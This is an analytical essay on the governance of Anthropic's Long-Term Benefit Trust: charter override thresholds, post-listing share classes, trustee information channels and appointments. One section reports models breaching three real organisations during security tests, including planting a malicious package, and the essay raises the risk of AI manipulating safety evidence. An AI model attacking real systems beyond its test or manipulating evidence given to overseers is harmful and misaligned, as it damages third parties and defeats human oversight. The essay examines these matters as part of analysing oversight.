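Altman was back within five days. According to TIME, the pressure came from Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists, and from the company's employees, who held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. The people who reversed the decision didn't need a vote on the board, because the employees could leave, and Microsoft and the other investors could make it hard for the directors to carry on without Altman.

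The comparison with a pause is imperfect, because OpenAI's board removed a popular leader rather than trying to stop a training run, and its public explanation gave employees little reason to accept the decision. Anthropic's directors could ask for something much smaller, such as a two-month halt for more tests, and publish their reasons. Employees would be less likely to revolt over that, and investors would lose less. But if Amodei refused and the board dismissed him, Anthropic's directors would be in much the same position as OpenAI's were.

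### What differs at Anthropic

Anthropic's directors would have support that OpenAI's lacked. When OpenAI's board members gave in, no outside body could reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the trustees could replace Class T directors who gave in, and the other stockholders could not use an ordinary vote to remove those who did not. The trustees would still face public criticism and the risk that stockholders would override the Trust.

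The founders are a greater obstacle at Anthropic than Altman and his allies were at OpenAI. They hold senior jobs as well as the special share, and The Straits Times noted that all seven were still at the company five years after founding it. They left OpenAI together, and they could leave Anthropic too if they disagreed strongly enough with a pause. Employees and investors might follow them. The model they had been training would stay behind, but they could train another at a company the Trust has no power over.

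Amazon and Google have less formal power over Anthropic than Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI might suggest. In 2024 Israel told TIME that neither company held voting shares, and a person familiar with the matter told the magazine that each owned less than 15% of Anthropic, whereas Microsoft was due to receive 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. Amodei called the two arrangements "worlds apart". Since Anthropic's listing, strategic partners have mainly been able to hold Class N stock, which carries no general vote.

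But Microsoft did not rely on votes either. Anthropic needs a great deal of money and computing power, and it buys much of its computing power from its investors. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that a board short of money might have to consider accepting a large technology company's terms. A long halt in training would make a shortage more likely, and any partner that could offer funds or relax a contract would gain leverage over the directors.

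A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the size of these investments is evidence about who has control. The commenter reasoned that a pause of months or years would amount to leaving the AI race, and that companies like Amazon and Google would not put billions into a company that could do that. Others replied that investors accept some chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough, and that these investors may have thought a long pause unlikely. The replies are more convincing, because the investments suggest that Amazon and Google did not expect a long pause but do not show that either could prevent one.

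Another participant thought that Anthropic's employees and leaders had much more practical power than its board. OpenAI's experience supports this. Anthropic's employees also own stock, and since November 2026 they have been able to see every day how bad news affects its price. But many of them chose the company for its position on safety. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's safety work, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. People like him might support a pause that the trustees had explained well, even against the founders' wishes. Nobody has tested this, and employees who trust the founders' judgement on safety could just as easily decide that the trustees were wrong.

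Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit and that governments had to take part. They had a personal interest in blaming OpenAI's structure for what happened there, but they had also used the power to dismiss a chief executive and seen the decision reversed within a week.

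## Who can amend or end the Trust's powers?

Trustees who used their votes against Anthropic's management could expect someone to try to take those votes away. Their powers come from two documents, and an opponent could try to change either one. The charter creates the Class T share and gives it the right to elect directors. The Trust Agreement governs who the trustees are and what duties they have when they vote the share. Before the listing, changing the Trust's rights in the charter required the agreement of the founders, most of the other voting investors and most of the board. Since the listing, the founders and employees together appear to have the decisive votes, but they probably still need support from directors the trustees chose.

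### Two routes in the old charter

Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition of a "Transfer Approval Threshold", the stockholder vote that was required before Anthropic could change the Trust's rights in its charter. Stockholders could reach the threshold by either of two routes.

The better-known route to a change was a single count of all the general votes, which required 75% in favour at first and later 85%. The count excluded non-voting preferred stock and any votes attached to the Class T stock, so the trustees could not help to defeat a change. Amazon and Google would also have had no say, if TIME was right in 2024 that neither held voting shares.

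The alternative was to win separate votes of the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock that investors bought in 2021, and all other voting preferred stock. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which typically entitles them to be paid before common stockholders. Employees who held common stock had no vote under this alternative.

| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
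|---|---|---|
| **Single count:** all general votes | 75% | 85% |
| **Group route:** founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| **Group route:** Series A preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| **Group route:** other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |
| **Either route:** directors | 75% | 75% |

The charter's Final Phase-In Date, when the Trust gained the right to elect its last director, fell in November 2024. The higher thresholds applied from the first anniversary of that date, in November 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference website, dates the increase to the phase-in date itself, a year too early. It also applies the later 75% test only to the founders' stock, although the clause also applied it to the other preferred stock. If Anthropic kept the wording when it revised its charter in 2025, the higher thresholds were in force for about a year before the listing.

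This timetable does not match Anthropic's 2023 statement that the required supermajorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in. They increased once, a year after the phase-in ended. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the Trust could elect a majority of the board, while stockholders could still change its rights under the lower thresholds. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to this clause, but he allowed that it might have referred to the Trust Agreement instead.

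### Who could agree to an override, and who could block one

Under the old charter, the group route needed far fewer votes than the 75% and 85% figures that summaries usually quote, so anyone who had the founders' support would have preferred it. Suppose a company has 100 general votes, of which the founders hold 30, the Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 50 and employees 10. Until November 2025, a bare majority in each of the first three groups, or a little over 45 votes in total, could have approved the end of the Trust's rights. From November 2025, approval would have needed 65 votes, made up of 22.5 from the founders, 5 from Series A and 37.5 from the other preferred investors.

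The founders had a strong veto on this route. If seven founders held equal stakes, four of them could have carried their group's vote until November 2025. After that it took six, because five out of seven is only 71%, short of the required 75%, so any two could block. The count might have been slightly different, because a separate voting agreement defined who was a founder. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, does not belong to Founder LLC. With eight equal holders, six would have had exactly 75%, and it would have taken three to block.

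Outside investors could have tried to go around the founders by winning the single count, but they probably would have failed. According to Financial Express, each of the seven founders held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the Class A stock just before the offering, or about a quarter between them. If they had a similar share of the old general votes, any five of them could have blocked an 85% vote, and all seven together could have narrowly blocked a 75% vote. The estimate is rough, because some of the shares that became Class A stock may not have carried votes before.

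The Series A investors also had a veto on the group route. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post listed Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of work on the dangers of AI, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors in that $124 million round in 2021. These two might have been less willing than others to remove a safety measure. But a large enough majority of all votes could override the Series A veto as well, and Stein-Perlman could not work out from public sources who held which voting shares.

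An override also needed the votes of at least 75% of the directors. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two directors could block it. If the Trust had filled all four of its seats, an override would have needed votes from at least three of the directors it had chosen. The 75% rule protected both the section that created the Class T stock and the article on amendments, so a simple majority could not repeal the rule and then weaken the Trust.

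### Five classes of stock

The listing left Anthropic with only common stock, so the old formula, which counted votes of preferred stock, cannot be used as written. Lichtenberg (2026) describes most of the new share classes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, other stockholders | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
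| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board's authorised seats | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

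Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, while the founders' holdings imply only about 7.4 billion Class A shares after the offering. As partners sell, the number of Class A votes could therefore grow a great deal, which would reduce each existing Class A holder's share of them but not the founders' 50.1%.

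The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of the prospectus that Anthropic filed. In the first draft, the Trust held control and there was no Class F stock. In September 2026, Anthropic asked its existing stockholders to approve the new arrangement, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which cited a report in The Information.

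Delaware law requires a board to propose any change to a charter, so the directors must have proposed this one first. At least one director chosen by the Trust therefore probably voted to give the founders half of the general vote. The trustees may also have had a formal opportunity to object. The 2024 charter required Anthropic to give the Trust five days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with 50% or more of the voting power, and Class F has 50.1%. However, issuing a new share may not have counted as selling or transferring one.

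The same reform changed the Trust's own stock. On 17 September, Anthropic combined every thousand Class T shares into one, leaving a single share, and the stock no longer has the small financial claim it had in 2023. If the old amendment rule still applied, these changes would have had to meet the Transfer Approval Threshold and be approved by 75% of the directors. They are the closest thing to a real use of the amendment procedure, but nobody seems to have contested them, so we can learn little from them about how the procedure would work in a dispute.

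### How the founders direct their share, and when they lose it

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes is recalculated for each stockholder vote. With 7.4 billion Class A shares, it would carry about 7.43 billion votes, and if Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, it would gain about a billion more.

Any four of the seven founders can normally direct the whole share. Some decisions need more than a majority, according to Libnanews's account of the final prospectus, which doesn't name them. The founders can vote their own Class A shares as they like. After the offering, these shares gave each founder another 1.6% of the general vote, according to Financial Express, so all seven acting together control about 61%.

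If the members cannot reach a majority, Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, subject to a quorum. Seven members who all vote cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, so the rule will matter more if somebody abstains or leaves. If six founders split evenly and Class A holders voted 55% to 45% in favour of a proposal, Class F would divide the same way and the proposal would pass with 55%. The founders' Class A shares would count towards that result. The Legal 500's commentator, a deal lawyer, said he would not have thought of handing the tie-break to the public.

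As founders leave, their power could become concentrated in fewer people before it ends. If a majority of the remaining members still decides, three founders could keep the share and two of them could direct it. Founders can stay in the LLC with very small holdings. Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say, so they could donate the 80% of their equity they have pledged to charity without losing control.

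The process that ends Class F begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Lichtenberg, writing about the October filing, says the share disappears at that point. According to Libnanews's account of the final prospectus, however, the company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Class F would then last 540 days, or about eighteen months, from the day the number of eligible founders fell below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end Class F, but it has no fixed end date.

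Class A stockholders would then decide general questions and elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The staggered board that KSL reported would also begin then. Seven directors might divide into groups of three, two and two, with one group standing for election each year. While the Class T share exists, buyers of Class A stock could not win a majority of the board however long they waited. If that share had also ended, the staggered board would still protect directors for a time, because a new owner of most of the stock would normally have to win two annual elections to fill four of the seven seats.

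The Trust's share has no expiry date. Libnanews reports that the Trust would keep its power over board seats after Class F ended, which is why Mowshowitz expects it to eventually run Anthropic. But the filing also provides for ending the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted by KSL. It also provides for a holder who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That duty would support a pause much less than the Trust would, because directors can satisfy it by weighing the public interest and then deciding to continue development.

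### Founders and employees against the Trust

Mowshowitz is probably right that the founders and employees together have the votes to overrule the Trust. Anthropic limits Class E stock to "certain limited matters", and Business Standard described it in September as stock that would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The founders already have 50.1%, so they do not need employees to break ties in an ordinary stockholder vote, but employees' votes would be useful in a dispute between the founders and the Trust over the Trust's own rights. Tallarita's example for NPR, in which founders and employees ally to neutralise those rights, suggests the same arrangement.

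That still leaves open how many employees must agree and whether the directors must agree too. Mowshowitz's list of takeaways gives no percentages, and Libnanews reports only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. If the rule is a simple majority of the Class F and Class E votes, counted separately, then four founders and just over half of the Class E votes would be enough, and half of the Class E votes could block. A rule that kept the old percentages for a count of all general votes would produce a different balance:

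| Share of general votes required | What a united group of founders would need from other Class A holders | What other Class A holders could block with |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Nothing | They could not block |
| 75% | About 35% of their votes | About 65% of their votes |
| 85% | About 61% of their votes | About 39% of their votes |

These figures use the founders' 61% and assume that every share votes. In all three cases, outside investors could not override the Trust without Class F, even if they voted unanimously.

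Employees might be a more reliable check on the founders than the old preferred stockholders were, because many joined for safety reasons. But they also work for the founders, and managers could change who votes the Class E stock over several years through hiring and dismissal. Employees who hold Class A shares would also have a financial interest in an early release. Because the Class E stock has no claim on profits, employees' Class E votes need not be weighted by their shareholdings.

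The founders could gain the most from an override. If the Class T share ended while Class F remained, and no other rule replaced it, the founders could elect the whole board. Before the listing, they would have shared that power with other stockholders after the same override.

If Anthropic's founders tried to take over the Trust's seats now, the dispute would probably end up in court. The Legal 500's commentator advised founders to settle control before the first public sale, as Anthropic did, and wrote that in Delaware today, "any step that touches a founder's control gets a lawsuit". A stockholder challenged Meta's October 2026 plan to issue non-voting stock. Stockholders also sued Cloudflare's founders in Delaware when they tried to add founder control seven years after the company's listing, and Anthropic's founders would be in the same position.

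The listing probably made it easier for the founders to override the Trust. Before, an override needed the support of six of the seven founders, half of the Series A stock and three quarters of the other voting preferred stock. Now four founders can normally direct Class F, unless weakening the Trust is one of the decisions that takes more, and they may need only the employees in addition. Outside investors have lost almost all their influence over an override. They can no longer start one with any hope of success, and the early investors have lost the separate veto that could have stopped one.

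### Whether stockholders can start an override

Even stockholders with enough votes to change the charter cannot put an amendment to a binding vote themselves. Under Section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the directors must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, and then the stockholders vote on it. Stockholders can ask the board to propose an amendment.

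One commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* asked how stockholders could call a vote against the Class T shares once the Trust had appointed three directors, and guessed that the answer was in the company's bylaws. Bylaws can settle who may call a stockholder meeting, but they cannot remove the board's role in amending the charter.

General stockholders elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. With a full board, a proposal against the Trust would need the vote of at least one Class T director under a simple majority, or three under the old 75% rule. A vacant Class T seat weakens this protection. If the three remaining Class T directors vote against the other three, the vote is tied. The March 2025 charter gave the chief executive a second vote in a tie. Amodei, the chief executive, might be barred from using it because he belongs to Founder LLC and would have a personal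 interest in the result. The trustees could prevent such a tie by filling the seat.

The greater danger for the trustees is that their own directors disagree with them. Suppose that in the dispute over a training run early in 2027, all six directors in office support Amodei. They could propose an override even under the old 75% rule, since six out of seven is 86%. The trustees would have to act before the board did. They could remove the three Class T directors, which would leave the board without a quorum. Delaware's default rule allows only directors elected by a class of stock to fill that class's vacancies, so the remaining directors could not appoint replacements.

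Without a quorum, the board could not propose an amendment. If a proposal had already gone to stockholders, the trustees might still elect directors who would withdraw it before the vote. A listed company must give stockholders at least ten days' notice of a meeting, and normally files its materials with the securities regulator even earlier. The trustees' removal power may therefore protect their own position better than it would help them force a pause.

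### Does the Trust have its own veto?

Section 242 gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would change its powers or special rights for the worse. This applies even to stock that otherwise has no vote, and a charter cannot waive it except for changes to the number of authorised shares. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so on the face of the statute, Anthropic could not amend its charter to remove the Trust's right to elect directors unless the trustees voted for it.

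Stein-Perlman reached a similar conclusion from the 2024 charter but doubted that conclusion. He read the clauses to mean that the Class T stock would exist forever unless the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the holder while the stock existed. He said this reading "seems crazy" because other provisions set out how stockholders could change the Trust's rights. He had also worried that Anthropic might amend the separate article on the composition of the board instead of the Class T section, but he thought the clause protecting the holder would prevent this.

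Section 242 makes his reading less strange, but the reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that a supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. For both to be true, an override must work by some means other than an ordinary amendment to the share's rights.

A charter can make a share's rights depend on a later event. Anthropic's could provide that the Class T share converts, or passes to another holder, when enough stockholders approve, without any amendment. The name Transfer Approval Threshold suggests such a provision, as does the filing's provision for a holder who is not bound by the mission. But Stein-Perlman found that only the Trust could convert the stock, which is evidence that stockholders could not trigger a conversion in 2024. Neither he nor Libnanews reports a clause that would force a transfer.

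The Trust Agreement or a stockholders' agreement might also require the trustees to vote the Class T share in favour of any change that enough stockholders had approved. The class vote would then take place, but the trustees could not use it to refuse. A merger might also avoid the class vote. Delaware courts have held that a class's right to vote on charter amendments does not automatically extend to a merger with the same effect, though careful drafters add wording that extends it. The board would still have to approve a merger, so the Class T directors could block one if they stayed loyal to the Trust.

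If stockholders need an ordinary amendment to change or end the Trust's powers, the Trust is protected by both its directors and its class vote. A clause that takes effect on a stockholder vote alone would remove both protections, and founders and employees could then act without any Class T director's approval.

### Changing the Trust Agreement

An opponent of the Trust might not need to amend the charter. Section 242 governs companies, not trusts, and the 75% board rule that Stein-Perlman identified covered only changes to the charter. If stockholders could amend the Trust Agreement directly, they might leave the Class T share unchanged and change who appoints the trustees. New trustees could then lawfully replace the directors without a charter amendment or class vote.

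Anthropic's 2023 description of the override covered "the Trust and its powers", which suggests that stockholders can change the agreement as well as the share. Stein-Perlman, who had not been able to see the agreement, expected it to give stockholders most of their real power over the Trust. The practical questions are whether the agreement requires the board or the trustees to begin the process, and whether its supermajority counts Class F. The founders hold about 22% of the Class A votes. If only ordinary shares count, the founders could block an 85% vote but would need a little help to block a 75% one.

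Without an override, no one could replace a group of trustees that had become incompetent or abandoned the Trust's purpose. But stockholders can also use the override against trustees who are doing their job.

### Who can sue the trustees

Only the company and its long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust Agreement, which is a separate matter from amending it. Morley and colleagues did not say what percentage of the equity those stockholders need or how long they must have owned it. The founders probably qualify, since they own about 10% of the company and have held stock since 2021. Someone who bought Class A shares on the first day of trading would have to hold them for the required period and join with other stockholders to reach the required percentage.

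These parties could ask a Delaware court to hold the trustees to the agreement. If a trustee accepted money for a vote, or the trustees chose a successor without first hearing from the chief executive as the agreement requires, the court could order them to comply, set aside their action or remove a trustee for breach of trust. A stockholder could not use the right to enforce the agreement to rewrite it, and a court would not normally overrule the trustees' judgement just because a pause was expensive.

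A lawsuit over a pause would probably rest on the Trust's purpose, which combines profit with the mission. The company could argue that the trustees had ignored profit altogether. That argument would be easy to make if they had removed three directors overnight and kept no record of how they weighed the financial cost.

The board controls any lawsuit the company brings, so a majority that supported the trustees could drop it. A serious challenge to a forced pause is therefore more likely to come from the founders as stockholders. They could also dispute whether the new directors were validly in office. Delaware's Court of Chancery hears such cases quickly and often bars a company from acting outside its ordinary business while they are pending. If the judge treated a training run already underway as ordinary business, the run could continue until the ruling.

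Nobody has a comparable incentive to sue trustees who do too little. When the Trust left board seats unfilled in 2024 and 2025, only the company and its larger long-term stockholders had the right to enforce the agreement, and both had little to gain from a stronger Trust.

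## What are trustees told, and when?

Trustees who wanted to stop a training run would need to know before it finished that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's staff write almost everything the trustees read about such dangers. The company has agreed to answer their questions, and since April 2026 it has promised them regular briefings. But its written reports on risk mostly cover models already in use, and its safety policy sets no deadline for telling the trustees about an accident.

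| Channel | What creates it | Who writes the information | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of major corporate actions | The charter, as Anthropic described it in 2023 | The company | Yes, unless stockholders amend it |
| Answers to trustees' requests | An agreement between the Trust and the company, described in 2023 | The company's staff | Yes, with exceptions |
| Inspection of board records | Delaware law | The board and its advisers | Yes, if the trustees have a proper purpose |
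| Risk Reports | Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's experts | Voluntary |
| Regular briefings | Responsible Scaling Policy, since April 2026 | The company | Voluntary |
| External reviews | Responsible Scaling Policy, since April 2026 | Outside reviewers whom the trustees approve | Voluntary |
| Safety roadmap | Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | Voluntary |
| Consultation on policy changes | Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Voluntary |
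| Reports of non-compliance | Responsible Scaling Policy | Employees, whose reports reach the board and not the Trust | Voluntary |

### What trustees can ask for

The trustees' widest right to information comes from a contract with the company. According to Morley and colleagues, it lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit to the Trust. It might refuse a request for records of how a particular customer used a model, but a request for the safety tests of a model in training should succeed, because Anthropic gave the careful evaluation of future models as an example of what the Trust was for.

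Trustees can use this right only if they know there is something to ask about. Stockholders could also weaken it. The lawyers wrote in 2023 that the same amendment procedures covered the charter, the Trust Agreement and the key agreements between the Trust and the company. A large enough supermajority could therefore presumably have cut the trustees' access to information without changing their power over the board. That would have attracted less attention than ending the Trust.

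Morley and colleagues mention no staff or advisers working for the trustees. "Resources" might include the time of Anthropic's researchers or money to hire outside experts, but the trustees would have to ask the company for either. They also have other work. When Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the Trust, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and chaired the board of a large foundation. Someone with those commitments has little time to read technical reports without help.

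The Trust's right to advance notice under the charter is narrower. Provisions like this usually cover events such as mergers and sales of control. Training models is Anthropic's ordinary business, so a new training run probably wouldn't require notice, however dangerous the model. Anthropic and its lawyers described this right three years before the listing changed the charter.

The Trust is also a stockholder, and Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records for a purpose related to their interest as stockholders. Choosing directors should count as such a purpose. Since 2025 the statute has mostly limited stockholders to formal records, such as minutes and the materials that directors received. The trustees could use Section 220 to find out what the board knew about a model, but probably not to obtain test results that never reached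 the board.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy sends them

Trustees receive most of their unrequested information under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The board could therefore end the trustees' briefings over their objections, although the Trust elects most of the board.

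The main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It presents evidence of what the models can do, describes the safeguards in place, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether the company's plans for developing and deploying models can go ahead. They send the report, the internal criticism and their decision to the board and the trustees only after that.

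Trustees used to get reports on new models earlier. Under the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force before February 2026, Anthropic sent the board and the Trust its reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before deciding to release it. Risk Reports are broader, but Anthropic does not have to publish one for each new model.

Anthropic needs the trustees' agreement in one situation. If it concludes that AI companies together are imposing a high risk, and a major part of its case for continuing is that its own models add little to the risk rivals already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This is the closest the policy comes to giving the trustees a veto over the company's plans. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so would presumably decide whether the comparison with rivals had played a "major role".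 The policy also doesn't specify what happens to models already in use if the trustees refuse.

Anthropic (2026) gave the trustees two further rights on 29 April, in version 3.2. Under one of them, the company must brief the trustees regularly on developments related to the Risk Reports, including model training, tests of what models can do, safeguards and risk analyses. It has not defined "regularly", which could mean every week or twice a year.

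Trustees can also request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The company selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trustees must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost no redactions. In a public review they can criticise the report and the company's conduct, as long as they do not reveal confidential information. The right to request a review could be more valuable than the briefings, because it would give the trustees an assessment that Anthropic's managers did not write.

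The policy gives the trustees no formal role in its system for reporting violations and does not require anyone to tell them about violations. Employees can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The board receives quarterly updates and is promptly told of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk.

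An employee could still approach a trustee privately. Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public, and at least 200 employees see the final Risk Report in full. Until July 2026 the policy gave the full report to all staff with regular clearance, so fewer people can now tell whether the trustees have received incomplete information.

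The trustees and all full-time employees also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's goals for improving its safeguards. The trustees could see from it that safety work was falling behind, but Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

### How far trustees can rely on the reports

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British institute GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". One employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions about models, signs off the report that justifies them, interprets the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, in October 2024. If he still holds it, two members of Founder LLC approve every Risk Report before the trustees see it.

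Candid reports can also be wrong. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company had disclosed this in its internal report and thought it had probably not substantially underestimated the models' abilities. The disclosure counts in favour of its honesty, but a trustee without technical help could not easily have judged how much the omission mattered.

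In its policy, Anthropic raises the possibility that AI systems will eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The company would then require much stronger evidence. Trustees who could not judge that evidence themselves would need outside reviewers to tell them whether it was strong enough.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that METR, an outside reviewer, had questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. Trustees who read only the company's version might have reached the same conclusion without knowing that the argument for it was weaker than it looked.

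### How soon trustees would hear about a training run

Risk Reports must cover the models Anthropic has released to the public, and any models in internal use that the company has determined pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. They don't have to cover models still in training, though Anthropic may choose to include them.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in mid-December 2026 and starts training a new model in January. Training ends in mid-March, and staff start using the model in April. If the company determines on 10 April that the model poses significantly greater risks than its predecessors, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the trustees might not read it until 10 May, eight weeks after training ended.

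The trustees might not receive the next full Risk Report until 15 June. If they immediately requested an external review, the reviewers would receive the report by 22 June, and Anthropic would ask for the reviewers' comments by 22 July. The trustees have the right to request reviews of Risk Reports, but the policy doesn't clearly extend that right to the shorter analysis in May.

Trustees who wanted to force a pause in training would therefore have to rely on briefings and their own questions. At a briefing in February they could ask for interim test results, and their agreement with the company would let them keep asking every week. If they waited for the written reports, the model would already be finished, and they would be deciding whether to restrict it.

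### Directors and outside evaluators

Trustees could learn more from the directors they have chosen. Delaware law gives a director much wider access to company records than a stockholder, and Anthropic's board receives the violation reports that the Trust does not. But directors generally have to keep company information confidential, though Delaware courts have sometimes presumed that a stockholder may see what its representative on the board sees. Class T directors owe their duties to the whole company, so a court might not treat them as the Trust's representatives.

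The safety and risk committee, on which Narasimhan and Liddell sit, would ordinarily report to the board, and stockholders have no automatic right to see its work. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, which does not mention the committee, Risk Reports go to the whole board. The trustees' connection to the committee is therefore mostly personal. They appointed Narasimhan, and possibly Liddell, and can ask them what the committee is worried about.

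In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company. They might be able to examine a model during training, which the external reviewers of a Risk Report normally cannot do. That would fill the largest gap in what the trustees learn, but only if the trustees saw the findings.

It is unclear whether the evaluators will report to the Trust. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect two months before Amodei made the promise, so it has no rules for them. Anthropic could treat them as external reviewers, which would give the trustees a say in choosing them. Otherwise, the trustees could request the evaluators' findings under the agreement with the company. But if the evaluators reported only to managers, the trustees would again have to know what to ask for.

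### The breaches disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had placed a malicious package in a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

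Three to four months passed between the earliest evaluations and the disclosure. Those dates do not show when the company noticed the breaches or told the board and the trustees. The policy does show the channels through which the news could have reached them.

The briefings were the most suitable way to tell the trustees about the breaches. Anthropic's commitment to brief them on capability tests took effect on 29 April, around the time of the first breaches, and an honest briefing on those tests could hardly have omitted the breaches. But if the company had found out in May and held its next briefing in August, the trustees could have learned of the breaches from the press first, without Anthropic breaking its commitment.

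A Risk Report might have taken just as long. Anthropic published its first in February, so the next was due by August. That report would have had to discuss notable departures from the safeguards described in the first, possibly including a badly configured test. It would have had to cover the internal model only if Anthropic had judged that model significantly riskier than earlier ones.

An employee could have reported the breaches as a violation of the policy, but it is debatable whether a configuration mistake counts as one. If the company had confirmed a violation that posed a material safety risk, it would have had to notify the board promptly. Hastings or Narasimhan could then have suggested that the trustees ask about it.

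The trustees would also have needed an accurate explanation. Mowshowitz quotes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this description, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

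The explanation affects what trustees should do. If the configuration was the whole problem, Anthropic could correct its tests and continue training. If the models had attacked targets they had reason to think were real, the trustees would have had grounds to ask Anthropic to stop training similar models. Trustees who received only the account given to Congress would have had little reason to ask for even the partial training pause that Anthropic chose that summer.

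## How are trustees chosen, and who has served?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have elected their own successors since then. Nine people have served. No rule Anthropic has announced lets its managers dismiss a trustee who wants to stop a training run, but the trustees consult the company before filling a seat. The Trust has been short of members for most of its existence and has had no AI safety researcher since April 2024.

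### Appointment, terms and pay

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its board had picked the initial trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes TIME as reporting that the company's executives had picked them. Both may be true, because Dario and Daniela Amodei were both executives and directors. Either way, the people the Trust was meant to check had a large part in choosing its first members.

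The trustees now vote on new members themselves, but must first consult the chief executive and the directors. When Richard Fontaine joined, he mentioned his "conversations with Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" in Anthropic's announcement, so the company's two most senior executives had spoken with him by then. The consultation requirement is not a veto, but trustees depend on managers for information and would probably hesitate to elect someone Dario Amodei strongly opposed.

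Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic did not say in 2023 whether terms could be renewed, but in practice they can. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, has served since the beginning, and Fontaine is past his first year. The trustees presumably re-elect one another. Anthropic hasn't explained in its announcements whether trustees vote on their own renewal, or whether the company has a say in renewals as well as in new appointments.

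A court can remove a trustee for breach of trust. Anthropic's 2023 announcement describes no other way to remove one mid-term, but terms are so short that the other trustees could wait and decline to re-elect a colleague.

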